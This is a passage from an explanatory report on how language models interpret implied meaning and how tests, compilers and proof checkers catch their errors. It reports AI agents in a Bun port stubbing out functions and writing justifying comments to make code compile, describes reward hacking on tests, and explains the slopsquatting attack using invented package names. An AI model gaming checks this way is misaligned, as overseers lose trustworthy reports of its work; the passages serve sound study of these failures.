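Cao and colleagues also used longer dialogues from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. The multiple-choice questions required identifying the punchline of a joke, the meaning of an ironic remark, or the point of a remark that deliberately breaks one of Grice's maxims. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

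| | English: jokes | English: irony | English: maxims | Chinese: jokes | Chinese: irony | Chinese: maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% | 67% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 48% | 47% | 10% | 35% | 23% |

At least one current model therefore does as well as ordinary native speakers at choosing the intended meaning from a list. But the comparison used only 60 questions per language, and the people all came from one university. Gemini may also have learned some of the scripts in training. The researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes but kept the original wording of the dialogue.

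Most of the other models scored below the human averages, and their mistakes differed from people's. On Chinese irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of people's errors. The difference was smaller in English, at 54% for the models and 45% for people. When the models were prompted to think about the speaker's mental state, literal readings made up a smaller share of their errors, but the models often chose another wrong meaning instead.

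In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), adding an explanation of Grice's theory to the prompt raised one small model's accuracy on irony from 47% to 70%. An instruction to reason step by step raised it only to 51%. The model must already have had some of the necessary ability, because a general explanation doesn't contain the answers. But the explanation also lowered its accuracy on deceit from 77% to 66%, so it may have made some interpretations more likely without improving the model's comprehension overall.

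### Natural conversation and changes of meaning

The remaining gap appears largest in unscripted conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 271 implicatures from several sources.

| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% |
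| Causal links in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
| Invented dialogues | 91% | 81% |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score on "some" is weak evidence that the models understood the implied meaning. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every item right when the researchers removed the sentence and its context and asked only whether the implied statement was true. In the terms of the Rational Speech Acts model, their prior probabilities already favoured "not all", so the correct answers didn't require reasoning about the speaker's choice of words.

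The low score on telephone conversations is hard to interpret for a different reason. The models had to answer "true" or "false", while people rated the likelihood of the implied statement on a seven-point scale. People were counted as recognising an implied meaning if their average rating for that item was above their usual level. In one conversation, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which is supposed to imply that the family plays golf near home. A careful reader might think this likely but not call it true.

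The researchers also tested whether models could detect when a speaker cancelled an implicature, as when the golf speaker adds that the house is taking up their time. This comparison is fairer because a person or model only had to judge the implied statement less likely than before. People did so in 92% of the telephone conversations, and the best model did so in 84%. When the test also required recognising the original implicature, the scores were 72% for people and 40% for the best model.

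GPT-5.4 nearly always kept its view after an irrelevant remark, but when a remark should have strengthened or weakened that view, it responded correctly in only 32% of cases. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from ten sampled answers, so they could have missed smaller changes.

The same words can also mean different things in different situations. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) places everyday questions in several contexts. When a timid guest asks a host sitting by a draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest is asking the host to close the window. On 400 difficult items, people scored 88%, compared with 67% for the best model, o3, and 62% for GPT-5.

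This gap almost certainly overstates the usual difference. Arai and Ren chose many of the items because models and people tended to disagree on them, and kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed. Still, the mistakes show that some models inferred too much. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

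### Requests that leave out the action

According to *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), the share of task prompts that only imply the requested action rose from 37.1% in 2023 to 52.0% in 2025. For example, a user might write "below is my essay" and expect the model to edit it. These prompts also include messages such as "Try again", which are easy to interpret from the previous turn.

Recognising indirect requests can still be difficult in practical work. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reworded instructions to software agents that search and handle email. Making the main request indirect lowered performance in all six combinations of model and system, and the drop was statistically significant in five. The task stayed the same, so this is good evidence that wording matters.

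Earlier results on single remarks were more favourable. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT-4o's interpretations closely followed people's for all three kinds of implied meaning tested. An email agent has to turn its interpretation into a search and an action, which gives it more chances to fail.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models are better at judging whether language suits its context than at producing language that does. For Llama 8B and the Olmo 2 models, the gap was 25 to 48 percentage points. These are small models, but current leading models had a similar gap when they judged research questions to be open and then wrote replies that obscured that they were open.

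### Familiar items and unclear questions

A model can pass a test because of how the test is designed. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* includes stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful because they don't know an important fact. The model has to say whether the speaker knew, and the correct answer is always no. LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score, but a model that always assumed ignorance would have done the same. The researchers therefore wrote new versions of the stories, including some in which the speaker probably did know.

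Familiar test items can have a similar effect. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models handled standard stories about false beliefs but failed after small changes to them. In the newer tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemini averaged 99% on jokes, irony and maxims in short English items from an older public test, and 87% in the television dialogues. Familiarity may explain part of that drop, but the dialogues also require readers to combine more information. The researchers had no human scores for the short items, so they couldn't tell how much harder the dialogues were for people.

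Poor tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2024 study that concluded people understood simple sentences much better than models did. A typical question was whether anyone had kissed Mary, given that Mary had kissed two people. The expected answer was no, although a kiss is often mutual.

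The original study reported human accuracy of about 90%. When Rakshit and colleagues repeated the test, people scored 85% if they could reread the statements and 73% if they couldn't, while GPT-5 did better than both groups. People and some of the weaker models made more mistakes on actions that are usually mutual. New participants also checked the models' longer answers. For 191 of the 840 answers, at least 80% of the people checking agreed that the answer was right, although the original study had marked it wrong.

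These mistakes came partly from sensible assumptions about the situation. A test that requires readers to ignore such assumptions measures something other than how well they understand a conversation.

### Acknowledging a false belief

A listener also needs to keep track of what a speaker believes, even when the belief is wrong. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could separate belief, knowledge and fact. The expanded study, published in 2025, put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The questions used 1,000 statements, half true and half altered to be false.

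In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that?" about it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the statement is true. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. On average, the newer models recognised 95% of false beliefs held by someone else, such as James or Mary, but only 62.6% of the user's own.

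A student might tell a tutor that they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then ask the tutor to list the student's current beliefs before a lesson. Correcting the claim is accurate and probably useful, but the list is incomplete without that belief. The tutor could record the belief and then correct it. A doctor may likewise need to know what a patient wrongly believes before deciding how to help. A model that only corrects the claim has addressed whether it is true instead of what the person believes.

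The test question is odd, though, because people rarely say what they believe and then immediately ask whether they believe it. A listener who follows Grice's maxims might look for a more sensible purpose and conclude that the user wants to know whether the belief is correct. Adding "really" to the question makes that interpretation more natural, and it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Asking what Mary believes makes more sense as a reading exercise, which may partly explain why models did better on such questions.

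Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open models with 18 expressions of belief or doubt. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points higher, but with "I seriously doubt", it was about 14 points lower. This is what we would expect if the models were checking facts, because they would then tend to reject a user's doubt about a true statement, even though the user has plainly expressed that doubt.

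To test this explanation, the researchers changed only the instructions. For "believe" and similar verbs, accuracy on false statements was 48.3% with the ordinary prompt. It fell to 37.2% when the prompt required fact-checking and rose to 80.7% when the prompt forbade it. Fact-checking therefore seems to cause many of the errors, and the models could often answer correctly when the prompt made the task clear.

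The result may overstate the models' ability to track beliefs, because the right answer was always yes. Telling the models not to check facts could have made them more willing to agree in general, which is the same kind of problem as in the faux pas test. Even with this instruction, about one answer in five was wrong. Nguyen and Salim also did not test the leading commercial models.

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that training models for factual accuracy has made them tend to correct users. This is plausible, but neither study compared models that differed only in their training. Developers have good reason to encourage corrections, since models can adopt a user's false claim under pressure. A useful assistant would have to resist the claim without denying that the user believes it.

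### When an offer is not an offer

In Persian etiquette, the literal reading of an offer or refusal is often wrong. *Taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which people may decline something they want, or offer something they expect the other person to refuse. For example, a taxi driver in Iran might tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time." A polite passenger insists on paying rather than saying thank you and leaving.

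*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 450 role-play scenarios about matters such as gifts, compliments and payment. Taarof was appropriate in 70% of them and out of place in the rest. The models wrote their own replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation set for its scenario. The researchers had taken these expectations from published descriptions of taarof and checked them with native speakers. GPT-4's judgments matched human ones in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 scenarios to three groups of 11 people.

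| | Taarof appropriate | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with taarof. Their replies were usually polite by ordinary standards. A separate classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% fitted taarof. Some replies fitted taarof for the wrong reason. In one scenario, GPT-4o insisted on paying for a meal, and its stated reason was that men customarily pay, but taarof would require the same insistence regardless of gender.

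Training Llama 3 8B on 345 scenarios considerably improved its accuracy on the 105 kept for testing. Where taarof was appropriate, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.0% when the model learned from good replies alone, and to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score, with a method that compares good and bad replies. Accuracy also rose where taarof was out of place, from 63% to 70%, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse every offer. However, that part of the test had only 27 scenarios, and all the test scenarios came from the same set of topics as the training data.

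### Scarce data or a general weakness

Scarce training data only partly explains the taarof results. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, although its weights had not changed. It had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but did not apply it in English, even when the prompt set the scene in Iran. Giving Llama 3 twelve examples in the prompt also raised its score by 20 points. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, scored only 40.7% in English, so more Persian text alone did not solve the problem.

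Comparing results in English and Chinese gives clearer evidence that training data matters. The Llama and Gemini models that Cao and colleagues tested averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models averaged 67.4% and 70.7%. Exposure to a language and its customs probably explains much of this difference, though the model families also differ in other ways.

In both languages, all eight models did worse on television dialogue than on short written items, which is harder to explain by language exposure. The models seem to have a more general difficulty combining hints across a conversation. But Gemini still did better than people on most of the dialogue questions, so a language model need not have this difficulty.

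Researchers could train a model on taarof and test it on an unrelated form of politeness to see whether it lacked knowledge of one custom or had a wider weakness in interpreting speakers. Gohari Sadr and colleagues leave that test to future work. If the model improved on the unrelated form too, it would have learned something about interpreting speakers, whereas improvement only on taarof would suggest that it had learned one more convention.

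## Code and formal proofs: errors a machine can catch

A program can check many things about another program, such as whether it follows the grammar of its language and gives the expected output, but no program can decide whether a passenger's reply to a taxi driver in Tehran is polite. Mechanical checks on code catch many of a model's mistakes, including many fabrications, but they can miss a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

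Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to show what a typical customer spends. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs and read the results. The agent decides to average the orders and writes this line in the programming language Python:

`statistics.average(orders)`

Python has a `statistics` module, but its function for computing an average is called `mean`, not `average`. The invented name is plausible because the popular mathematics library NumPy has an `average` function.

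### Four checks on one line

Python's parser accepts the line because a module name, a dot, a function name and an argument in brackets appear in the right order. The parser checks grammar, not whether the function exists. The fake citation to Varghese v. China Southern Airlines would pass a similar test because its format was correct.

A type checker reads a program without running it and compares each name with what the libraries provide. It would report that `statistics` has no `average` function. Many Python projects don't use a type checker, though.

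Without one, the mistake has no effect until the program reaches that line. Python then fails to find the function and stops with an error. If the line is in a rarely used part of the program, the shop could run for months before this happens.

A test reveals the failure earlier by running the code on a chosen input and comparing the output with an expected value. Suppose the agent writes a test with five orders, of £10, £12, £14, £16 and £948, and an expected answer of £200. The test fails because of the invented name.

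The agent's software then copies the error message into the context window. The message names the module and the missing function, which makes `mean` a likely correction. The agent edits the line and reruns the test, which passes. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, the answer came from the same model that had invented the case. Here the error message came from Python, which looked for the function in the module and didn't find it. The model could still make the same mistake in another program, because its weights haven't changed.

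The program is still wrong. Four of the five customers spent £16 or less, so £200 is a poor measure of what a typical customer spends. The median, £14, would be much better. The agent took "typical" to mean the mean and wrote the test on the same assumption, so the test doesn't catch the misreading.

### How many errors get through

Suppose 60% of an agent's drafts are right, and the tests accept all of these and reject 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the tests would accept 600 right ones and 20 of the 400 wrong ones. About 3% of the accepted drafts would be wrong, compared with 40% of all drafts.

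On a harder task, a larger share of the drafts that pass the same tests are wrong. If only 10% of the drafts are right, the tests accept 100 right drafts and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted drafts are wrong. Letting the agent try until something passes would produce more finished programs, but it wouldn't lower this percentage if the attempts are independent.

If 100 of the 400 wrong drafts in the first task correctly implement a misreading of the request, and the tests contain the same misreading, all 100 will pass, along with 15 of the other 300 wrong drafts.

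| Task | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Share of accepted drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of drafts right | 600 | 20 | 3% |
| 10% of drafts right | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 60% right, with 100 misreadings built into the tests | 600 | 115 | 16% |

Misreadings made up a quarter of the errors before testing and 87% afterwards. This matters for the claim that errors concentrate where a task needs situated understanding. If checks catch coding errors but miss misreadings, finished work will show that pattern even if the model is no worse at interpreting requests than at writing code.

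### Checks as rewards in training

Developers also use these checks in post-training. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program runs tests on each one. Solutions that pass receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Training then makes the tokens in the passing solutions more probable and those in the failing solutions less probable.

In a simple version, the size of each adjustment depends on how far a solution's reward is from the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek used a method like this to train R1, the model that spelled out "DEEPSEEK" and counted its letters correctly.

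To give a model similar practice at taarof, a developer would need someone or something to judge each reply. Gohari Sadr and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge replies in their tests, but another model's judgment is not a mechanical check.

Code can pass its tests without doing its job, however. A function that returned 200 for every list of orders would pass the shop's only test. Exploiting a test in this way is called reward hacking, and training makes such a trick more common once the model has produced it. Tests that reject 95% of ordinary mistakes may therefore reject a smaller share of the mistakes that remain after training. Hidden tests with different orders would catch the function that always returns 200, but they would miss the use of the mean if whoever wrote them had also read "typical" that way.

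The reward also gives the agent no reason to ask the owner what "typical" means. An agent that submits a question instead of a program fails the tests and gets no reward, much as "I don't know" gets no points on a quiz graded only right or wrong.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually install packages of other people's code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent package names, just as they invent court cases and references.

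In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. They took package names from the install commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Of the 2.23 million names they collected, 19.7% were not in the package registries. On average, the commercial models, all versions of GPT, invented 5.2% of their package names, and the open models invented 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

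Models often invented the same package name again when given the same prompt. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Asking twice and comparing the answers reduced errors on factual questions, but it would miss many invented packages.

This stability also enables an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. An attacker asks a popular model many programming questions, notes which invented package names recur, and publishes malicious code under one of them. When the model suggests that name to somebody else, the install command downloads the attacker's code, which can run immediately. Before the attacker registered the name, the command would have failed and exposed the fabrication.

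The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names it mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek, the only model with public weights, was no longer far behind the others, but the lowest rate was no improvement on GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the original study. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. He also tested the models without tools, so an agent that can look up packages might do better.

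All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers do not seem to be exploiting this on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and registry records link one of those packages to malware. Some of these people may have been researchers or trying to protect the name. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

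Small models, which people can run on their own computers, still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval reduced this to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names as the model generates them.

A lookup can confirm that a package exists, but not that it is the one the programmer needs. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 suspicious suggestions from coding models. About half of the names did not exist, but the rest did, including `pil`, which looks like the well-known imaging package Pillow but has a separate entry in the registry. A lookup would find `pil`, much as it would find Kaiser Steel, a real case that had nothing to do with Mata's argument.

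The check can also flag correct code. For example, Python code imports the package scikit-image as `skimage`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some imports like this as fabrications. Fixing this and several other problems lowered every model's measured fabrication rate by about a fifth.

### Bun and its tests

Mechanical checks are most useful when something already defines the right behaviour in detail. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a good example. It describes how Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code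 well would have needed about a year.

The agents had to guess very little about what users wanted, because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the tests compare actual and expected results almost 1.4 million times.

Sumner used the errors found by each check as a list of work for the agents. Once the agents had translated the files, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software divided among them. When the program compiled and ran, the failing tests became the next list. Other copies of Claude reviewed each change for faults and caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled successfully.

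The agents also got code to compile without doing the task. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with stubs, placeholders that do no real work. They also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner changed the instructions so that the reviewing agents would reject code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

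The tests eventually passed on all six platforms, and Sumner checked that the system was actually running them. But users and developers still found 19 errors that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For instance, an `assert` command in the Zig program added a file to a list while checking a result. The agents translated it into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which disappears from the version that users receive. The developers' debugging version therefore worked correctly, but the users' version never added the file, which sometimes broke a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it.

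In another error, an agent left a temporary value of 64 in place of 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 errors, and there is outside evidence that the new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product (Willison, 2026). The port is impressive evidence of what agents can do with a nearly complete specification, but Sumner supplied much of the judgment. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, read a lot of the code himself, and changed the agents' instructions when they went wrong.

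### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Most requests for software don't come with an existing program that does the job. In open-source projects, a maintainer decides whether to merge a proposed change, which has to suit the rest of the code as well as pass the tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by models, most of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know who had written which change.

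The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after the adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of these changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code. Some did not fix the reported problem at all, although they passed the tests meant to confirm the fix. In the earlier arithmetic, these last changes count as wrong drafts that the tests accepted.

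The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't measure today's models. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

Scores on tests alone have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also concludes that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures ability well, partly because models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training, a problem called contamination.

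FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to build the maintainer's judgment into the grading. Maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the weighted criteria it meets. Ordinary tests cover some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

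In one task, the model had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a longer warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of the warning would go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker. No test of the program's current output could detect the problem, because recognizing it requires knowing why the project wanted the function.

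The grading also checks the tests that models write by running them on the original code, before the model's changes, and requiring them to fail. A test that passes on that code doesn't detect the problem. This check would expose an empty test but not the shop's test, which would fail as required before the agent wrote the function and would still contain the wrong idea of "typical".

Lu and colleagues also took precautions against cheating. Task writers tried to pass each of their own tasks with a deliberately wrong solution, then tightened the criteria if they succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version gives zero to attempts that look up the solution online. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* has a separate section on reward hacking.

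The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), is harder. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. These are weighted scores, not the share of solutions a maintainer would merge, so they can't be compared directly with SWE-bench results.

Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, says that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) similarly found that conflicts with the user's requirements stood out among the errors of older coding models. But FrontierCode's scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from misunderstanding, because they also reflect bugs, style and the quality of the model's tests. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes they reviewed, so a very good programmer might also score well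 below 100% on FrontierCode.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A test covers only the inputs somebody chose, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems, and proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. If a model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean rejects the proof, just as Python rejects an invented function.

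Lean's version of a stub is the word `sorry`, which a writer can put in place of a missing step. Lean accepts the file with a warning. This is useful for work in progress, and the gap is easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`. A proof without such gaps is therefore much stronger evidence than a program that has passed its tests.

The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. Someone could prove that the shop's function returns the mean of every possible list of orders, and the owner would still see £200. Statements can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, which can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. If a mistake makes a theorem's conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both below 5 and above 5,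 any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing.

A problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how people check a statement in practice. One case uses three groups of numbers: sums of different powers of 3, such as 13 (9 + 3 + 1), sums of different powers of 4, such as 5 (4 + 1), and sums of different powers of 7, such as 7 itself. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding at most one number from each group, as 25 is 13 + 5 + 7. It asks the same about any list of different bases, each at least 3, if subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results gives at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is ½ + ⅓ + ⅙, which is exactly 1.

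In November 2025, Boris Alexeev took a Lean version of this problem from a public collection of open problems and gave it to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted. Alexeev compared the code with the explanatory comment beside it and noticed that the comment required the sum to be at least 1, but the code required it to equal 1. The code therefore covered fewer cases than the problem did. He corrected it, and Aristotle proved the corrected statement too.

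Comparison with the original papers revealed a larger difference. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues asked a harder question, in which the sums may not use 1, the zeroth power of every base. They also required the bases to have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Erdős later posed the problem without mentioning common factors, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow the 1s. Aristotle proved the version that allows 1s, which turned out to have a short proof, and left the 1996 question open.

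AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, but somebody still has to compare each formal statement with the question people meant to ask. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because a statement may be a few lines long and its proof thousands. The reader also has to check any new definitions the statement uses. For the Erdős problem, the comparison involved reading papers from the 1990s and working out what their author meant.

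## Do errors concentrate where context matters?

Many of the cases so far seem to fit the claim that errors concentrate in tasks that need situated understanding. AI systems can write proofs that Lean accepts, yet many models have recommended walking to the car wash. But the error rates from these cases can't be compared directly. The package studies counted invented names as a share of all package names, the European broadcasters counted answers with at least one significant problem, and Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. To test the claim, researchers need to give the same models different kinds of task and score every task the same way.

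### Four subjects in one benchmark

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question describes a mechanic on trial for assault and asks whether a court would admit a witness's account of the mechanic's travel plans. A coding question asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular job. Another language model played the user and asked a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers.

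The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read their full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, didn't match the citation or didn't fully support the claim. For example, one answer cited the right paper for its claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. The judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether a source was genuine and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim, but this comparison covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions.

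Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge assessed each one as a whole and counted it as a hallucination if it contained at least one nonexistent package, function or argument. The table shows hallucination rates for some of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested, all using models from the second half of 2025.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
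| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

Coding had the lowest rate in 15 of the 17 configurations. The exceptions were the two DeepSeek models, which did better in law.

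This result is hard to interpret because coding was scored differently. The coding rate is the share of whole answers with at least one invention, while the other rates are shares of individual claims. If an answer calls 20 functions and each has an independent 2% chance of being invented, the answer has a 33% chance of containing an invention. Coding would look much better if the judge had scored each function call. But the coding judge looked only for things that don't exist, so code that ran and did the wrong job would pass, whereas a wrong detail about a real medical guideline would count as a hallucination.

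Law and medicine are easier to compare because the judge scored both claim by claim. Without search, every model had a lower hallucination rate in law than in medicine. We would expect the opposite if the need for situated understanding explained these rates, because some of the legal questions describe people in particular circumstances. The medical questions are more like those on a written exam, such as how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer.

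This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the judge checked whether the answers described their sources accurately, not whether the advice suited the facts. A model could accurately cite the rule on hearsay, misapply it to the mechanic's witness and still get a perfect score. Although the benchmark measures misstated sources well, it is a poor measure of how often models misread situations.

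### Missing sources and unsupported content

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported how often the source was wrong and how often it failed to support the claim. These categories overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Content not fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
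| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search eliminated most of the bad references, but about half the time GPT-5.2 still made claims that its sources did not fully support. Part of the problem was that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links in their search results. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, which probably explains much of the difference between them. A model that describes a paper it has found but not read is guessing, so its errors don't necessarily show that it misunderstood the paper or the user.

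The strict criterion also raises the rate, because the judge treated partial support as no support. The effect can be large. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied a quotation for 511 claims, and every quotation gave at least partial support, but only 60.5% of the claims had full support. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 83.1% had at least partial support and 44.1% had full support. Many failures in such tests are therefore claims that go somewhat beyond their evidence.

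Search didn't lower the rate in every case. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate rose by 2.1 percentage points in law, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 points in coding. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but search cut GPT-5.2's coding rate in half. Newer models probably have lower rates overall. Queen and Zou, whose study of 50 findings is discussed below, report that hallucination in niche subjects has become less common but has not disappeared.

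In conversations about law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common with each turn. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. In coding conversations, hallucinations became less common with each turn. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations started with broad requests to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to invent things.

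### Common and rare programming languages

The coding results allow a cleaner comparison because the programming language changes while the judge and general type of task stay the same. Averaged over the 17 configurations, 35% of answers about Python contained a hallucination, compared with 45% for R, 53% for Scala and 54% for Elixir.

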